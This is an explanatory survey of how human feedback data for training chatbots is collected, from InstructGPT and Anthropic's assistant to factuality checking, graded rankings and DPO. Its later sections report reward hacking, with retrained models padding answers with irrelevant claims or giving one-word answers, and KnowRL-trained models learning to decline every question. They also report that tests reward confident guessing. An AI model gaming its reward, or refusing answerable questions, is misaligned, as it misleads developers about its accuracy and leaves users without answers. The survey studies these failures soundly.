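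Ouyang and colleagues write that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. Training for them would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and OpenAI put off deciding when it should. Different applications tolerate different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests. The finished model usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm. When asked for toxic text, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

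### A small model beats a large one

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to get it to follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest model, reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

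Ouyang and colleagues checked whether this result depended on the raters or the test prompts. Raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the contractors did, which suggests that the contractors weren't just favouring a model that had learned their own tastes. The test prompts came from people already using InstructGPT, which might have favoured it, but the results hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

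Demonstrations produced only part of the gain. A model trained on them alone beat GPT-3, whether or not GPT-3's prompt included examples. But raters preferred the full InstructGPT, which was also trained on rankings, to the demonstration-only model 73% of the time.

Some of InstructGPT's failures probably came from what the contractors wrote and what OpenAI told them to reward. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. The researchers suspect it hadn't learned to challenge false assumptions because too few training prompts contained them. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspect this came from telling contractors to reward responses that admit uncertainty. The model also learned to handle requests unlike most of its training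 prompts. It could often follow instructions in French even though more than 96% of the data was in English, but it sometimes answered in English.

### ChatGPT's trainers play both parts

InstructGPT learned mainly from single requests. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT with a different kind of training data. People OpenAI calls AI trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and a model suggested replies for the assistant's part. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form and mixed it with these conversations. To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them.

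Suggestions save typing and may help a trainer who is short of ideas. But when a trainer accepts one unchanged, the model is trained on its own wording as a demonstration. OpenAI did not publish how often trainers did this, or how many dialogues they wrote.

OpenAI identified a deeper problem with demonstrations, which is that the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned rather than what the trainer knows. Suppose a trainer looks up Ohio's deadline for returning deposits and writes "Your landlord has 30 days" in the assistant's part. If the model learned this fact in earlier training, the demonstration teaches it to use what it has learned. If it didn't, the demonstration may teach it to state a deadline confidently whether or not it has learned one. A trainer who writes "I'm not sure" may instead teach the model to withhold something it has learned. In a review of later experiments,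 *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage of training makes it fabricate more.

ChatGPT also tended to guess what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked. Having trainers write both sides of a dialogue may have contributed to this, though OpenAI does not say so. A trainer who has just written the user's message knows what it means and has to make an effort to reply as if they didn't.

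### Anthropic's workers choose at every turn

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe a different approach at Anthropic, in which workers wrote almost no demonstrations. The starting model behaved as if its prompt always began with a few sample dialogues with a polite assistant, which was enough for it to hold a conversation. Workers chatted with it and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies at each turn, which produced about four comparisons per conversation. In a second version of the task, workers tried to provoke harmful replies.

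Anthropic collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with the starting model. Another 52,000 came from a version that usually generated 16 candidates and used an early reward model to select among them. The last 22,000 came from models that Anthropic retrained roughly once a week for five weeks, so that workers always compared fairly recent output. Workers marked how strongly they preferred a reply, but Anthropic used these ratings only to discard the weakest preferences.

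Anthropic's researchers read the workers' side of the conversations and kept the people who wrote well about varied subjects, on the theory that they would also be good judges, whereas OpenAI had tested whether candidates ranked responses the way its researchers did. At the start, about 20 workers on Amazon's piecework site Mechanical Turk were producing some 80% of the data, which kept the reading manageable. Anthropic's researchers later found that they agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with more than 70% in OpenAI's summary project.

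Anthropic also had workers review one another's conversations, and found that people who brought up difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, since better conversations made the choice between replies harder. Low agreement therefore did not necessarily mean careless work, and dismissing workers for it could have removed some of the most useful ones. Despite the noise, the comparisons produced a model that workers clearly preferred to the starting model.

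The instructions largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant but were strict about made-up information. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat. The guide marks a reply as bad when the chatbot claims to have asked "my son Cody", who lives on a farm with three cats and two dogs. It also rejects a made-up statistic and a link to a website that may not exist. Workers still often chose replies with dead links.

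Anthropic also compared its models with professional writers. It hired the writers to compose nearly ideal conversations, then removed the assistant's last reply from each and had its models write a new one. Workers preferred the model's reply to the writer's 56% of the time when the model was trained to be both helpful and harmless, and 51% of the time when it was trained only to be helpful. Bai and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because many of the writers' questions were easy and not very realistic. Another reason for caution is that the models, unlike the writers, had learned from the choices of this pool of workers.

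### What writing teaches and choosing doesn't

A written dialogue can show the model something it never does by itself. If neither reply asks the tenant which state they live in, a worker who can only choose between the two can't show the model that it should ask. In the last stage of the project, Anthropic let some workers edit a reply, and it recorded the edited version as preferred to the original. These workers could add a missing question, but edits made up less than 10% of the data from that stage.

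Choosing between responses has the advantage that the worker sees the model's actual mistakes. Someone who writes both parts of the tenant's dialogue would probably never think of inventing a national deadline, so the model can't learn from that dialogue that doing so is wrong. A worker who notices the false deadline in a live chat can reject it. In Anthropic's format, the worker who judges the responses also asked the question and so knows what it meant, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had to work that out from a stranger's prompt.

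The worker's choice also decides where the conversation goes next. On the harmfulness task, workers always picked the worse reply, so the conversations got worse as they went on. This let workers explore how badly the model could behave, but the data contained little about how to recover from a bad start. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend that others have workers continue from the better reply. ChatGPT's comparisons did not have this problem because they were taken from random points in finished conversations, where the ranking could not affect what came next.

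### Volunteers build conversation trees

Companies kept most of their feedback data private, so outside researchers had little to study. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset built with more than 13,500 volunteers. The dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings.

The project split the work into small tasks so that a volunteer who left halfway would not spoil a conversation. One person wrote an opening prompt, others replied as the assistant, and others answered those replies as the user. Other volunteers labelled messages for spam and quality or ranked the assistant's replies. Since several people could answer the same message, each conversation grew into a tree. The tenant's question might get three replies, each followed by a different next question, and every path from the opening prompt to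 a final message would be a complete dialogue.

So many volunteers wanted to write opening prompts that the project held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Of 66,497 trees, 52,159 consisted only of a prompt that had not yet been selected. Replying as the assistant took more effort and often some research, so it earned more points on a public leaderboard. A separate "Trollboard" ranked the users who drew the most complaints, which helped a few moderators find the worst offenders.

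The project had no hiring process, so nobody controlled who took part. In a survey of contributors, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. A small number of enthusiasts produced much of the data. Most of the data was in English or Spanish. Spanish was so common because well-known figures in the Spanish machine learning community had publicised the project.

The data worked well for supervised fine-tuning, but the rankings helped less than OpenAI's had. Of two models built on Meta's LLaMA, the one also trained with reinforcement learning scored higher in a chat ranking (1068 against 979) and slightly higher on general language tests, but it did worse on a programming test and no better on a set of mixed tasks. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the rankings helped less partly because their volunteers ranked replies written by people, whereas OpenAI's contractors ranked replies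 from the model being trained.

Anthropic had run into the opposite mismatch. Its reward model had been trained only on model-written replies. On a question about US presidential elections, it scored a fluent human-written explanation with factual errors much higher than an admission of not knowing. Neither team ran an experiment to isolate the cause, but both cases suggest that a reward model is most reliable on the kind of text its raters compared, which in reinforcement learning means text from the current model.

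### How many demonstrations are enough?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a developer needs thousands of demonstrations. They trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000, with no reward model. Raters judged its responses at least as good as those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of an earlier OpenAI model trained with human feedback 65% of the time. The researchers proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities from its original training text and that later training mostly teaches it the form of a good answer.

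LIMA's 1,000 examples still took considerable work. The researchers wrote 200 of the responses themselves and called the job laborious. Most of the rest came from question-and-answer sites and wikiHow, where readers and editors had already picked out the good ones. The responses were also long, and by a rough estimate from average lengths, they contain about as much text as InstructGPT's nearly 13,000 demonstrations.

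In tests on a smaller model, Zhou and colleagues found that variety and quality mattered more than quantity. Training on answers to varied questions led to higher grades than training on equally polished wikiHow articles, whose prompts all ask how to do something. Filtering out poor answers raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not raise it. But an AI model gave all of these grades, and it graded helpfulness, not whether the trained model had learned anything difficult.

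Dialogues made the clearest difference. LIMA's original 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 test chats the model failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and twenty they edited from comment threads. The share of replies rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The change is large, though the test used only ten chats and the researchers graded them themselves. It seems the model could already hold a conversation and needed only a few examples of the format.

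*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites earlier work in which formatting and style stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more. Its own experiments suggest that a few demonstrations teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning. But those experiments used a model with only a billion parameters and tasks whose answers, unlike a reply to a tenant, can be checked by a program.

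*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much a model still has to learn by the length of the shortest program that gets it to a given score on a task. The length includes any examples or changed parameters in the program. Programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong results on some tasks. But the best scores sometimes required gigabytes when the model had only its original training. After further training by the developer, much shorter programs reached the same scores. This explains how both sides could find evidence for their view. A small set of demonstrations can bring out a lot of ability, but the last part of the improvement may take far more data.

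Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models on different datasets of demonstrations. How well a model could predict a dataset's text before training was often a better guide to the benefit of training on it than how closely the dataset resembled the test. A person writing demonstrations can't judge this predictability by reading them, but the developer can measure it before paying for more.

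## 2021 to 2026: checking the facts in a response

A rater can tell which of two responses is clearer and which follows the prompt better by reading them, but judging which is true usually requires evidence from outside the responses. For example, the sentence "US landlords must return a deposit within 30 days" is false, but nothing in it shows that. A rater who doesn't already know has to guess, and may mistake confident wording for knowledge. The reward model is then trained on the guess as if it were a judgment about truth.

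Telling raters to look things up only partly solves the problem. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) points out that checking an answer that gives no references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. A rater who searches for deposit deadlines may well find a page about Ohio, where the deadline is 30 days, and conclude that the false claim is right.

### The model brings its own sources

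WebGPT, built at OpenAI, shifted part of the research from the rater to the model. Nakano and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser that let it search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. The browser saved each quoted passage as a reference, and the model wrote its answer from those references. GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so contractors first recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of themselves answering questions in the same browser. Most of the questions came from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five.

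Raters then compared pairs of the model's answers. For each answer, they rated how trustworthy its sources were and marked every claim for relevance and for how well the sources supported it. They gave an overall verdict only after doing this for both answers. They did not have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. In the verdict, raters were to weigh unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer dealt with the question. Under these rules, a rater who knows nothing about deposits can still mark down a 30-day deadline that has no source.

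Each comparison took about ten minutes, compared with a few seconds for each pair of Atari clips in 2017. The 21,500 comparisons took about 3,600 hours of work, mostly by people with university degrees. Raters agreed 73% of the time, no more often than InstructGPT's contractors, though the two tasks are too different to compare the rates fairly.

Training used only the overall verdict. When the researchers also had the reward model predict some of the other ratings, it did not get noticeably better at predicting verdicts. Marking the claims was useful because it made raters read carefully, though for most of the project it was optional in nine tasks out of ten.

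The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to the contractors' answers 56% of the time. New raters, who saw the answers without references, preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to invite popular misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative.

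Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, WebGPT relied on a poor source and answered that one can "make a wish come true by the power of thought". Citations also make an answer look more authoritative, so readers may check it less.

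### Supported, but not true

DeepMind's GopherCite gave raters less to read. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, had the model give a short answer and a single quotation. Software forced the quotation to match the source word for word, so raters did not have to check for invented quotes. They answered two questions about each response:

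- Is it plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply?
- Is it supported, meaning that the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true?

An answer can be supported by its source and still not answer the question. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that has them there. The page it quoted supported this claim, but the claim doesn't explain why the seeds are on the outside.

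Raters also chose the better of two responses. To join the project, they had to agree with the researchers on 85% of a test set. The researchers used the 33,242 rated pairs to train a reward model that predicted which response raters preferred and whether each response was both plausible and supported. WebGPT did not use its raters' narrower judgments in training.

GopherCite's responses were plausible and supported for 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that needed an explanation. Human-written answers to the short questions, paired with passages from Wikipedia, were plausible and supported 83.5% of the time. Menick and colleagues then had the system output "I don't know" whenever the reward model's score fell below a threshold. When it answered only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, its results rose to over 90% on the short questions and over 80% on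 those that needed an explanation.

The same questions to raters worked badly on TruthfulQA. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The format encouraged such answers, because a model that must quote a source can't easily say that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow when hardly anyone has published a page explaining that. A short quotation is also unlikely to establish that "No US president was ever an AI researcher", although the statement is true.

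DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, held conversations and could decide whether to search the internet. In Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, raters read the conversation and said whether the next reply needed support from the internet. They then saw four candidate replies, two with evidence and two without. They answered the GopherCite questions for each reply with evidence, and for each reply without it they said whether the reply was plausible and whether facts from the internet could support it. Finally, they picked the best of the four, and these choices trained the reward model to recognise both good answers and when evidence improved them. Sparrow's decisions to show evidence matched the raters' view about 90% of the time.

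Raters judged 78% of Sparrow's replies with evidence to be plausible and supported by that evidence. Because this does not measure truth, some of the researchers also fact-checked 100 separate conversations using outside sources. They rated about 80% of the answers true or mostly true. The two figures cover different conversations, and the fact-checked ones contained whatever questions people happened to ask. Glaese and colleagues add that anyone looking for false answers from Sparrow can easily find them.

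Raters for Sparrow saw one extract of around 500 characters at a time. If the extract began just after the word "Ohio", a correct sentence about the state's 30-day deadline would seem to support the false claim that the deadline applies nationwide.

### One claim at a time

A long response usually mixes true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 separate pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. The study therefore had people check each piece separately. In the tenant's case, "US landlords must return a deposit within 30 days, so yours has already broken the law" would be split into one claim about the deadline and another about this landlord.

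The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT split each biography into single facts, and freelancers corrected the list. Other freelancers looked up each fact in Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography's score is the percentage of its facts marked supported. Biographies that a system declined to write do not count.

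| System | Facts per biography | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 40.8 | 9.3% | 71.5% |

When two freelancers checked the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system. That is well above the 73% typical of comparisons, as expected when the question is narrower and the source is fixed. But when the researchers re-examined 30 PerplexityAI facts that freelancers had marked as not supported, they found that three of the marks were plain errors and five concerned subjective statements, such as a journalist's praise for an actor that PerplexityAI had copied as if it were fact. The biographies were also less accurate towards the end, so a rater who checks only the first few claims will tend to overrate the response.

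Checking cost $4 per biography. The freelancers earned $15 to $25 an hour, so $4 paid for about 10 to 16 minutes of work, or well under a minute per fact. They could work this fast because the answer was usually on one known page.

Claims on other subjects cost far more to check. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, hired three professional annotators to check 1,913 claims that language models had made about rumours on Japanese social media. Each claim came with up to ten web pages from sources the researchers had approved in advance. The work cost about $7.50 per claim, or about $85 per response, since responses contained 11.3 claims on average. Of the claims the annotators could settle, 21% were false, including one that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. Almost half the questions had answers that could change over time,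 so the researchers attached a date to every verdict.

Even experts disagree about such claims. In *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI news reporting, experts who checked factual claims had an agreement score of only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Nine true claims or four

After people have checked every claim, somebody still has to decide which response is better. Suppose response A makes ten claims, nine of them true, and response B makes four, all true.

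| Instruction to the rater | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most accurate (share of claims that are true) | 90% | 100% | B |
| Choose the most informative (number of true claims) | 9 | 4 | A |
| Choose one with no false claims | Fails | Passes | B |

B wins here under both "most accurate" and "no false claims". If one of B's claims turned out to be false, B would be 75% accurate and A would win on accuracy, but both would fail "no false claims".

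Each instruction would train a different habit. Rewarding the share of true claims encourages a model to make only safe claims or to pad its response. If A added ten trivial true claims, its accuracy would rise to 95% even though the error remained. Rewarding the number of true claims produces long responses, with no penalty for adding a doubtful claim. Under a ban on false claims, the model learns to leave out anything uncertain, and "I don't know" always passes.

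*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses the ban as a training reward. A response gets 1 if a check against retrieved documents finds nothing wrong with it and 0 otherwise. This reward could teach the model to stop saying anything useful, so training also penalises the model for drifting from its starting version. Response B and "I don't know" both earn 1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. In theory, then, false answers become less common while the balance between answering correctly and declining stays the same.

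Other researchers combine accuracy and detail in one formula. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, describe a method called FactGRPO, whose reward includes these two terms:

> S / (1 + T) + λ log(1 + S)

T is the number of claims, S is the number that the evidence supports, and λ sets the weight given to detail. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when a response makes no claims, but it can also change which response scores higher. With λ at zero, A scores 9/11, or 0.82, and B scores 4/5, or 0.80. A therefore scores higher on the term meant to measure accuracy, even though B has no errors.

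All these rules count every claim equally. Response A's one error could be a wrong date in an aside or a wrong deadline that the tenant is about to quote in a letter. A rubric can give more weight to claims like the deadline.

### Handing the checking to a program

Human checking was expensive, so researchers automated it. Min and colleagues automated their own method by having a language model look up each fact, and its scores came within 2 percentage points of the human ones. They used it to grade 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to grade by hand. In 2024, Google DeepMind extended the idea to other subjects with SAFE, which splits a response into claims, rewrites vague ones so that they make sense alone, drops irrelevant ones and looks up the rest with a search engine. According to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), SAFE's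 developers reported that it sometimes did better than non-expert human annotators.

That paper's own fact-checking program also matched the correct verdict on long factual responses more often than human annotators did. The paper suggests that people suffer from fatigue and time limits. But AI checkers' scores depend on their setup. Without the fact-checking program, GPT-4o scored from 63% to 78%, depending on its instructions and how the researchers read its answers.

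Newer comparisons show how hard it is to tell which judge is right. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students and a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, judged the same 200 biographical claims. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77%, while the students agreed with each other on 73%. The model could therefore stand in for either student, but agreement this low means that all three made many mistakes or that many of the claims were unclear.

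*NewsBench* had a fact-checker review more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A program may be better than a busy expert at noticing a word like "all". The review covered only disputes in which the AI was stricter than the experts, so it can't show how many errors the AI missed.

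Models are less accurate at checking the claims that matter most, those that directly answer the user's question. Niwa and colleagues gave six models the web page that their annotators had relied on and asked them to judge each claim. The best overall, Claude Sonnet 5, was right 75% of the time, but only 67% on direct answers, against 77% on supplementary claims. The other five models showed a gap in the same direction. Four smaller models also lost accuracy when they saw the whole response along with the claim. When one of them had the key passage as evidence, seeing the whole response raised the share of claims it marked as supported from 54% to 93%, even though it had been instructed to judge only the claim. It seems to have treated the rest of the response as evidence.

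Using such a checker as a reward creates two more problems. Reinforcement learning needs rewards quickly, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes the usual claim-by-claim web searches as too slow to supply them during training. The model can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward, which is known as reward hacking. Amatya and colleagues retrained one eight-billion-parameter model with each of five published methods for making models more factual. Except in two results on long responses, none of the retrained models did significantly better than the original.

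The models had instead learned what their rewards encouraged. FactGRPO gives credit for any claim the evidence supports, even if it is irrelevant to the prompt, and 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with it contained irrelevant claims. A model trained with a method designed for short quiz answers gave one-word answers to requests for long explanations. Some of the retraining was much shorter than the original, in FactGRPO's case a tenth as long, so the methods may work better at full scale. But the tests also gave credit for irrelevant claims. When the researchers stopped counting those claims, the accuracy of every model that gave long answers fell by 4 to 15 percentage points.

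### Cardiology questions for people who aren't cardiologists

Everyday rating jobs may allow far less checking than these experiments did. In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported on guidelines for contractors who evaluated Google's chatbot Gemini through the outsourcing company GlobalLogic. According to Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*, raters could previously skip a prompt that required expertise they lacked, such as a specialised question about cardiology. The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the subject. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that they could still skip a prompt only if much of the prompt or response was missing or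 the content was harmful.

Google told Engadget that its raters do many kinds of work across its products and give useful feedback on more than an answer's content. This defence is partly reasonable, because someone who knows nothing about the heart can still tell whether a reply is readable and polite. Whether the policy does harm depends on what happens to the note. If the rating becomes an ordinary comparison, the note is lost, and a preference for the more readable reply also counts in favour of what it says about the heart.

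In 2025, Google told the Guardian that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reposts the newspaper's report. If this is right, an uninformed rating would not train Gemini, but it could still mislead Google about how accurate Gemini is. The report also describes small groups of specialist raters at GlobalLogic, including people with doctorates in physics. Most of the early recruits had been teachers.

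### Why a model guesses

If a rater can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, a wrong guess scores as well as a right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that tests reward guessing even when the marking is perfect. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

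Suppose a model has a 20% chance of naming the correct deposit deadline for the tenant's state. The table shows its average score for guessing, and how high that chance would need to be for guessing to score better than "I don't know".

| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average for a 20% guess | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only right answers count | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
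| A wrong answer costs one point | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.6 | 50% |
| A wrong answer costs three points | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2.2 | 75% |
| KnowRL, a training method | 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.4 | 67% |

Kalai and colleagues argue that models make false statements partly because their original training text does not always let them distinguish true statements from false ones. These errors persist, they say, because developers tune models to do well on tests that penalize expressing uncertainty. They recommend changing how the leading tests award points. In their view, adding separate tests for made-up facts would not help much while the leading tests still rewarded guesses.

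Penalties for wrong answers can lead a model to decline too many questions. KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reran, gives a point for declining, and a model trained with that reward can learn to decline everything. This happened in every run that used the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) in the published code, and in every run that skipped an initial round of supervised fine-tuning. The model that KnowRL's developers had released declined most questions on a test of short factual answers, but its score still went up because the scoring left out those questions.

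Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a measure of how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describes the company's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including some on which a model would do better to admit ignorance. When the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guessed instead of declining, out of those it did not answer correctly.

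The rate is a share of only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and had a rate of 50%, it would give 20 false answers and decline to answer the other 20 questions.

A low rate does not require much knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, at 1%. The next lowest rates were 12% and 13%. The most accurate model in that ranking, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly.

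## 2023 and 2024: graded rankings and constrained prompts at commercial scale

OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The following year, Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for the chatbot version of its Llama 2 model. Meta's report, *Llama 2* (2023), describes 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as the company added workers and existing workers became faster.

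A worker wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model and chose one. Conversations averaged about four turns. Workers judged helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines, and Meta trained a reward model for each. Meta left out every safety comparison in which the worker preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it assumed that safer responses are better.

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. Its researchers compared 180 human-written examples with the model's own responses and found that the model's were often just as good, so they decided workers' time was better spent comparing responses.

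### Why old comparisons lose value

Each new version of a model writes different responses, and a reward model can quickly become less accurate on them. For example, early versions might often invent a national deadline for returning deposits. After raters reject those responses and the model stops inventing deadlines, the next version may instead put five paragraphs of general advice before its question about the tenant's state. None of the old comparisons covers that fault, so the reward model may score such a response too highly. Meta therefore collected comparisons of responses from the latest versions before each new round of training.

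Meta kept old comparisons in the reward model's training data, along with public datasets from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and saw no harm from the mixture. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the next generation, describes six rounds of the same cycle. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available and the chatbot mainly on the newest.

Training only on recent material can also make a model lose skills. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2's chatbot only on responses from the second, and the new version was worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta reports that adding the best responses from all earlier versions solved the problem, but gives no figures.

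### How much better is the winner?

A plain comparison records only which response lost, whether the fault was a dangerous mistake or an awkward phrase. Meta therefore also asked raters how much better the winner was. The options were significantly better, better, slightly better, and a single grade for negligibly better or unsure.

To use these grades, Meta subtracted a margin, m, from the difference between the two rewards:

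> loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. In the earlier example, the reward for the tenant's Response B was 0.8 higher than for Response A, and the loss was 0.37 when the rater picked B. If the rater calls B significantly better and m is 1, the loss rises to 0.80, and the rewards have to be 1.8 apart to bring it back down to 0.37. The push towards a wider gap also grows, from 0.31 to 0.55.

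The table shows the loss in this example for each grade. It also shows how often Meta's reward models agreed with raters on comparisons kept out of training, when the models were trained with no margin, the margin shown, or a margin three times as large.

| Grade | Margin | Loss in the example | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, this margin | Accuracy, triple margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.80 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
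| Better | 2/3 | 0.63 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.49 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.37 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |

The margin raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. Tripling the margin helped slightly when one response was clearly better but hurt on near-ties. It also pushed rewards towards extremes, which Meta warned could disrupt reinforcement learning. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

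In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at the chipmaker NVIDIA instead multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, so that a "much better" verdict counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Their reward model scored 92.7% on a standard test, compared with 91.5% for models trained with either the plain loss or the margin. Even so, according to Lambert, most developers reduce grades to a winner and a loser.

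For Llama 3, Meta trained only on comparisons marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the rest, probably because reward models did little better on near-ties than the 50% expected from guessing (see the accuracy figures above). But near-ties became much more common as Llama 2 improved, because raters increasingly had to choose between two good responses. As a model improves, a developer that discards near-ties will therefore waste more of its raters' work unless the prompts also get harder.

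### Correcting the winning response

Llama 3's raters could also edit the response they had chosen or tell the model how to improve it. Suppose a rater prefers Response B but notices that it leaves out what the tenant can do if the landlord refuses to pay. The rater adds, "If the landlord still refuses, you can look into small claims court." The result is a ranking of three responses, with the edited B first, the original B second and A last.

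This ranking contains three comparisons. The two versions of B differ by a single sentence, so comparing them gives the reward model much clearer evidence of what was missing than comparing B with A, which differ in almost everything. As in Anthropic's 2022 project, editing also lets the rater add something that neither response contained.

### Training on pairs without a reward model

Llama 2's chatbot learned from its reward model through reinforcement learning and by imitating its own highest-scoring responses. For Llama 3, Meta replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO trains the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

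It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a drift penalty, π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). As before, π is the policy and ρ is the starting model, while Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives:

> r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

In other words, a response's reward can be read from how much more likely the policy is than the starting model to produce it. Z(x) is a problem, because calculating it would mean adding up a term for every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. The loss becomes:

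> loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / ρ(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / ρ(rejected)])

The starting model, which stays fixed throughout, is the reference model. Without it, the loss would compare the raw probabilities of the two responses. A long response usually has a far lower probability than a short one because it contains more words. Dividing each response's probability by its probability under the reference model removes this effect and leaves only the change from training.

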